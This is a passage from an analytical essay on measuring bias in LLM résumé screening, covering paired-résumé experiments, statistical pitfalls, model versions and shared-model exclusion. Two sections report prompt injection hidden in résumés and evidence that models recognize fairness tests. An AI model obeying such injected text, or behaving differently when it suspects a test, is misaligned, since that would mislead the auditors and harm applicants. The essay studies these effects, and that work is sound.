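A more serious problem is that the definition also counts flips that the attribute didn't cause. In the McNemar example earlier, 70 flips favoured the near version of the dispatcher's résumé and 40 favoured the far version. If random flips are equally likely in both directions and living farther away never helps an applicant, about 80 of the 110 flips are random and 30 are due to distance. A model that cited distance in all 30 of those and in none of the others would have a citation rate of 30 ÷ 110 = 27%. The definition would label the bias unverbalized even though the model cited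 distance every time it changed the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once, at a setting that allows random variation, so they can't tell how many of their flips were random. This probably doesn't overturn their main findings, since some citation rates were very low. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited ethnicity in just 1.7% of flips in the loan task. But for rates closer to 30%, a researcher should use null pairs to estimate the number of random flips before concluding that a model left out its reasons.

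### What a citation proves

A model can also mention a fact without using it. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, and in the loan task it sometimes added that they were irrelevant, but it may have favoured one group anyway. Roy and colleagues found that the screening models they tested often made decisions that diverged from their stated justifications. Only a comparison of the two versions can show whether a fact that a model dismisses still changes its decision.

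Even an accurate explanation may give an unfair reason. In the admissions task, Grok inferred that an applicant named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority and wrote that this added "diversity value", although the prompt contained no instruction to consider diversity. Stating such a reason makes it easier to challenge but doesn't justify it. If a model wrote that it had rejected the dispatcher because she lived 25 miles away, the employer would still need evidence that distance affected the work.

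Explanations are most useful for deciding what to test. If a model's explanations often mention early shifts or a missing address, a researcher can write pairs of résumés that vary those facts. The pairs are still needed to measure the effect, because a remark that the commute "may be a concern" could accompany a penalty of one point, ten points or none.

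## What these experiments cannot establish

Suppose a careful experiment shows that a screening model scores the dispatcher seven points lower at 25 miles than at 2. To conclude that a deployed screener wrongly harms distant applicants, one must also assume that they can do the job as well as nearby ones and that the effect holds for weaker and stronger applicants than those tested. The employer's system must also behave like the tested model, and other employers must not make up for the lost interview. The experiment supports none of these assumptions, though better designs can test some of them.

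### No record of who would have done the job well

Invented applicants never start work, so nobody can check whether the applicant the model rated higher would have been the better dispatcher. Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by creating résumés whose correct ranking they know in advance. They used language models to write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications in 186 real job descriptions. They then made weaker applicants by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger applicants by adding one to three preferred qualifications.

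Two rules define the right answer. An applicant who has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more should win, and two applicants with the same relevant qualifications should tie. The researchers gave nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, pairs of résumés and allowed them to abstain. The models chose the stronger applicant this often:

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
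|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The lower figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude and the higher for résumés written by Gemini. Most errors were abstentions, and for the median model only 7% were choices of the weaker applicant. On real résumés from an online forum, the success rate was 9 points lower on average, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

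This is a useful minimum standard, because a model that often overlooks a missing qualification is a poor screener however it treats addresses. But the two rules apply only after someone has decided which attributes are relevant, so we can't use them to decide whether distance or an employment gap should count.

The rules do help when the job makes distance irrelevant. Suppose the dispatcher works entirely from home, and the researcher adds Spanish, a preferred qualification, only to the 25-mile version. The two versions are otherwise equal in everything relevant, so a model that still picks the nearby applicant has made a mistake. For the office job, where distance may matter, each applicant has an advantage that the other lacks, and the rules don't determine which one the model should pick.

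An employer could check its own records for the answer, but these cover only the people it hired. If the heating company has hired distant applicants only when they were outstanding, its distant dispatchers may perform better than its nearby ones, even if a long commute makes any given person worse at the job. A cleaner method is to pick some applicants near the cut-off at random, hire them regardless of their scores, and compare their lateness and performance a year later. This takes time and requires the employer to hire some people the model ranked lower, but it measures how people perform in the job, which résumé pairs cannot do.

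### How hidden differences can reverse a result

An employer who applies the same standard to two groups can still appear to favour one of them, even if the groups are equally good on average. The economists Heckman and Siegelman raised this objection to field experiments in 1993.

Suppose an employer interviews anyone whose total ability is likely to reach 70. Total ability is the score for what the résumé shows plus a hidden part, such as patience with angry customers, which averages zero in both groups. The hidden part follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 among applicants in work and 20 among applicants out of work. The larger spread is plausible, because some unemployed people lost good jobs when a firm closed and others were dismissed for poor work. For an applicant with a visible score of *x*, the chance of reaching 70 is

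Φ((*x* − 70) / *σ*),

where *σ* is the group's standard deviation and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. The results are:

| Visible score | In work (*σ* = 10) | Out of work (*σ* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 31% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 84% | 69% |

An applicant with a visible score of 60 needs a hidden part at least 10 points above average, which is more common among unemployed applicants because their hidden parts vary more. For an applicant with a visible score of 80, the hidden part can be up to 10 points below average, and employed applicants meet that requirement more often. A researcher who sent out weak résumés would therefore report a preference for unemployed applicants, and one who sent out strong résumés would report the opposite, even though the employer uses the same threshold and the same average for everyone.

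Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, used this argument to dispute the results of audits in Washington, Chicago and Denver. He argued that the racial gaps in hiring might come from the quality level the researchers had chosen for their applicants, a level that such studies rarely report. The same mechanism can hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer deducts 5 points from every unemployed applicant. Their chances become 23% at a visible score of 60 and 60% at a score of 80. If the study used weak résumés, with a score of 60, unemployed applicants would still seem to have an advantage over employed ones (23% against 16%).

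*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) proposed a correction that requires résumés of different quality. When the hidden part varies more, the visible part makes less difference to an applicant's chances, so the researcher can estimate the spread from how strongly callbacks respond to qualifications. In the example with the 5-point penalty, raising the visible score from 60 to 80 moves employed applicants from 1 standard deviation below the threshold to 1 above it, and unemployed applicants from 0.75 below to 0.25 above. Unemployed applicants move half as far, so their spread must be twice as large. The researcher can then calculate that employed applicants have a 50% chance at a visible score of 70 and unemployed applicants at 75, which gives the 5-point penalty.

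The correction assumes that a qualification is worth the same in both groups. If a year of experience counts for less when an applicant's skills have faded, experience will improve unemployed applicants' outcomes less, and the method will overestimate the spread in that group. Neumark suggests checking this with several qualifications. If only the spread differs, the effect of each qualification should be weaker for unemployed applicants by the same factor.

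Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names, which suggests that unobserved qualities vary more among applicants with Black names. The correction increased the estimated penalty for a Black name from about 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9. But it also increased the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4, and the difference in variation could have been due to chance.

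Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, extended the reanalysis to ten field experiments. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after the correction. In the labour market, about half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A loss of significance is only weak evidence that there was no discrimination, because the correction can add considerable uncertainty.

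Whether the objection applies to a screening model depends on what the researcher asks for. If the model rates suitability from 0 to 100 and the researcher averages the differences between paired scores, there is no threshold, so unequal spreads alone can't reverse the result. But a prompt that asks for the probability of hiring, as Hoffmann and colleagues' prompt did, reintroduces a threshold. If the model's scores reflected the same assumptions as the employer's decisions in the example, they could be 16 and 31 for the weak pair and 84 and 69 for the strong one.

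The objection also applies to yes-or-no decisions. Neumark points out that if every employer saw the same two résumés and reasoned in the same way, they would all make the same decision. The percentages arise because employers differ or make errors. With a single model, they arise instead because base résumés differ and the output varies between runs. A gap among weak résumés therefore accurately describes how the model treats weak résumés, but the gap among strong ones may differ in size or even direction.

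Researchers are especially likely to make this mistake if they choose base résumés close to the cut-off, where decisions flip most often. The remedy is far easier to apply when testing a model than when testing employers. A researcher can write résumés for weak, middling and strong dispatchers, report the effect of a year out of work separately for each group, and collect scores as well as decisions. If the effect changes direction between weak and strong applicants, a single average would be misleading.

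### Other models and later versions

A result for one model may not hold for the next, and the clearest evidence is the reversal that Gao and colleagues found between older and newer models. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, though two of these results were no longer significant after a strict correction for testing many models.

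Among OpenAI's models, the gap in favour of White names reversed to 0.61 percentage points in favour of Black names with GPT-4o mini in 2024, then almost disappeared with GPT-5.4 mini in 2026. The gender gap also changed direction between models, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and Claude 3 Haiku favouring women by 5.80. Models from the same company and year could also differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, favoured them by an insignificant 0.16.

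The reversal between generations rests on a single model from 2023, so it is less secure than the finding that models differ. The researchers used only one prompt and switched off the reasoning that some models can do before answering. Most importantly, they varied only names. Developers have an obvious reason to train models not to penalise Black applicants, but they may never have considered commutes. The effect of distance could be more stable than the effect of names, or it could change unpredictably as a side effect of other training. The closest evidence on employment gaps is the parental-leave test by Veldanda and colleagues, in which construction jobs went from having the largest penalty to the smallest between two versions of Claude.

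An employer can deal with most of this by keeping its résumé pairs and rerunning them whenever the supplier changes the model. Published results are less useful for this purpose because many employers will have moved to a newer version by the time the results appear. They are better evidence of which attributes to test than of how large an effect to expect.

### How a product differs from a test

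Some products remove information from a résumé before the model receives it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes software that masks personal information and puts the rest into a standard format, including a list of skills. If a product masks the address, a line such as "25 miles" never reaches the model, and an experiment that includes this line will overstate the penalty for distance. But other facts, such as the town where an applicant last worked, can still suggest where the applicant lives. Masking an address also does not hide an employment gap, which is visible as long as the résumé includes dates.

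Other parts of a system can add a penalty that the model doesn't have, such as the location multiplier in the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions could succeed about 96% of the time in a poorly protected system, but less than 6% of the time when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the employer's rules. Staff without the authority to waive a requirement could get the model to waive it about 65% of the time, and better controls cut this to 1%. In a poorly protected system, these interventions could matter more than a few points for distance.

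People may also make the final decision, so the gap in interviews can differ from the gap in the model's recommendations. Suppose the model recommends 50% of nearby dispatchers and 43% of distant ones, and a recruiter interviews 80% of those it recommends and 20% of the others. The nearby dispatchers' chance of an interview is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 50%. For the distant ones it is 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 45.8%. Because the recruiter doesn't always follow the model, the 7-point gap shrinks to 4.2 points. But if the recruiter also prefers candidates with short commutes, the gap in interviews could be larger than 7 points.

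Human review can't be relied on to remove a model's bias. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. A test of the complete system should therefore include the recruiters, if they agree to take part.

### Whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test

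Two applications that are identical except for one fact look like an experiment. If a model detects this and answers more carefully than it would when screening real applicants, the test will understate its bias.

Models can recognise some tests. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed five recent models the ranking requests each had been given earlier and asked what the requests were for. When the four applications in a request differed only in names that suggested race, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting. They chose that answer every time when given a list of possible purposes.

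The experiment can't show whether the models tied all four applicants because their résumés were otherwise identical or because the request was recognisable as a fairness test, since the two always occurred together. When asked afterwards, the models described requests they had tied as fairness tests, which could suggest that they were hiding their preferences. But they did so equally often for requests that varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood, which they had also tied. A model can also identify a test when asked without having considered this when it ranked the applicants.

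The models' answers also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When applicants in a group had different qualifications, which disguised the comparison of races, only 2% of the unprompted answers mentioned a fairness test. When the models were given a list of purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised groups. They also chose it for 74% of similar groups with no racial comparison, so the list apparently led them to that answer.

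The strongest hint that disguising a bias test changes its results comes from a study of charitable giving rather than hiring. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the gap was $121. The models may have detected the test when only the names differed, but a simpler explanation could be that an equal split is the obvious answer to otherwise identical requests.

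Vohra and Ravikiran found no such gap in hiring, even in the disguised groups. After adding more rankings, they ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than about 0.05 places in a list of four. The models therefore had no sizeable racial penalty in this task that the obvious tests could have missed. The result doesn't extend to distance, which the experiment didn't vary.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronoun six older open models would use for a person with, for example, a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or took the form of a test question, the models became more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". The wording of a test can therefore change how biased a model appears, but this result may not apply to scoring applications, which is a very different task from choosing a pronoun. Karvonen and Marks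 found larger gaps when they added realistic company details, but the reason is also unclear, because the details changed the task as well as making it look less like a test.

None of these experiments shows that a model's suspicion of being tested changes its hiring scores. A direct test would keep the applications the same and vary only that suspicion. A researcher could score several hundred pairs of dispatcher applications with the employer's ordinary prompt, then again with an added sentence saying the request is part of a fairness audit. If the distance penalty fell from seven points to two, the model would be responding to the announcement. That wouldn't prove the model had been suspicious without the announcement, but it would be a good reason to distrust tests that a model could recognize as tests. If the penalty stayed at seven, suspicion would be a much less serious concern for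 that model.

Submitting each version of a résumé in its own conversation makes a test less obvious, and a commute is a less familiar subject for a fairness test than race.

### Many employers using similar models

A résumé pair measures how a fact about an applicant affects one decision, but it also matters to her whether that fact counts against her everywhere she applies. Suppose ten employers each reject 50% of employed dispatchers and 60% of those who have been out of work for a year. If the employers decide independently, all ten reject about 0.1% of the employed dispatchers and 0.6% of the unemployed ones. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off and job description, they reject the same people, so 50% of the employed and 60% of the unemployed get no interview. A résumé-pair experiment would measure the same 10-point effect in both situations.

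*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured how far models agree. The researchers tested ten open models from different companies, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, most of which require a degree. The researchers changed the name and graduation year of one applicant in each pair to signal eight combinations of race, gender and age, and ran each combination 20 times. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

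The later training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model independently had a 50% chance of rejecting each applicant, at least nine would reject the same applicant only about 1% of the time. Most of the increase seems to come from better judgment. After the training, job titles, degrees and skills explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%, so the models agreed more because they were responding to the same qualifications. Applicants have less reason to complain if every model rejects them for lacking the required skills than if every model rejects them for their age.

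But exclusion rates also differed across the eight groups, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% among the assistant versions, mostly because of age. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants (aged 45 to 58) and 14.5% for younger ones (22 to 35). The later training lowered older applicants' chances of being chosen by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. Shifts in the effects of race and gender were smaller and came mainly from one or two unusual models.

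The age result may partly reflect employment history. The researchers signalled age by changing the graduation year but kept the applicant's jobs and skills the same. Neumark warns that when an older applicant has no more experience than a younger one, employers are likely to view the lack of experience unfavourably. A model might likewise have penalised a 55-year-old for apparently gaining little experience in thirty years. The study didn't vary employment gaps or distance, so it can't show whether different models respond similarly to them.

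The experiment is also a limited picture of the labour market. The models were fairly small, the profiles were short summaries instead of full résumés, and the models had to choose one applicant from each pair. All ten models judged the same pair for the same vacancy. Real employers have different vacancies, cut-offs and competing applicants, so an applicant whom a model rejects for one job may be the best candidate for another.

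There is also some evidence from real hiring. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used screening software from the same supplier. Applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than if the employers had decided independently, and 10% of those who applied for four jobs were rejected for all four. By contrast, in a field experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, rejection by every firm was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently.

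The comparison is suggestive, but shared software is not the only possible explanation. Real applicants differ greatly in quality, and every employer tends to reject weak ones, whatever software it uses. Researchers usually give invented applicants similar qualifications, so fewer of them are weak enough for every firm to reject. The study also found that pooling all the supplier's recommendations hid racial disparities that were visible in individual positions. An audit that combined office and remote jobs could hide a distance penalty in the same way.

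Résumé pairs can provide part of the missing evidence. A researcher can submit both versions of each dispatcher's résumé to several models, for several employers' vacancies, and count how many applicants all the models reject. If the models all reject 12% of the employed versions and 20% of the unemployed versions, the 8-point difference measures how much more often a year out of work leads to rejection by every model. Bone and colleagues argue that regulators should run standard audits across firms, because a single employer can't see whether its rejected applicants are getting interviews elsewhere.

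Agreement between models is probably more dangerous for people with employment gaps than for those with long commutes. The dispatcher who lives 25 miles from the heating company may live 2 miles from another employer, where the same model would give her the higher score, but a year out of work appears on every application she sends. Distance becomes a similar problem for someone who lives far from nearly all suitable jobs, as in the poor districts of Washington that Phillips studied, because the distance penalty then applies to almost all her applications too.
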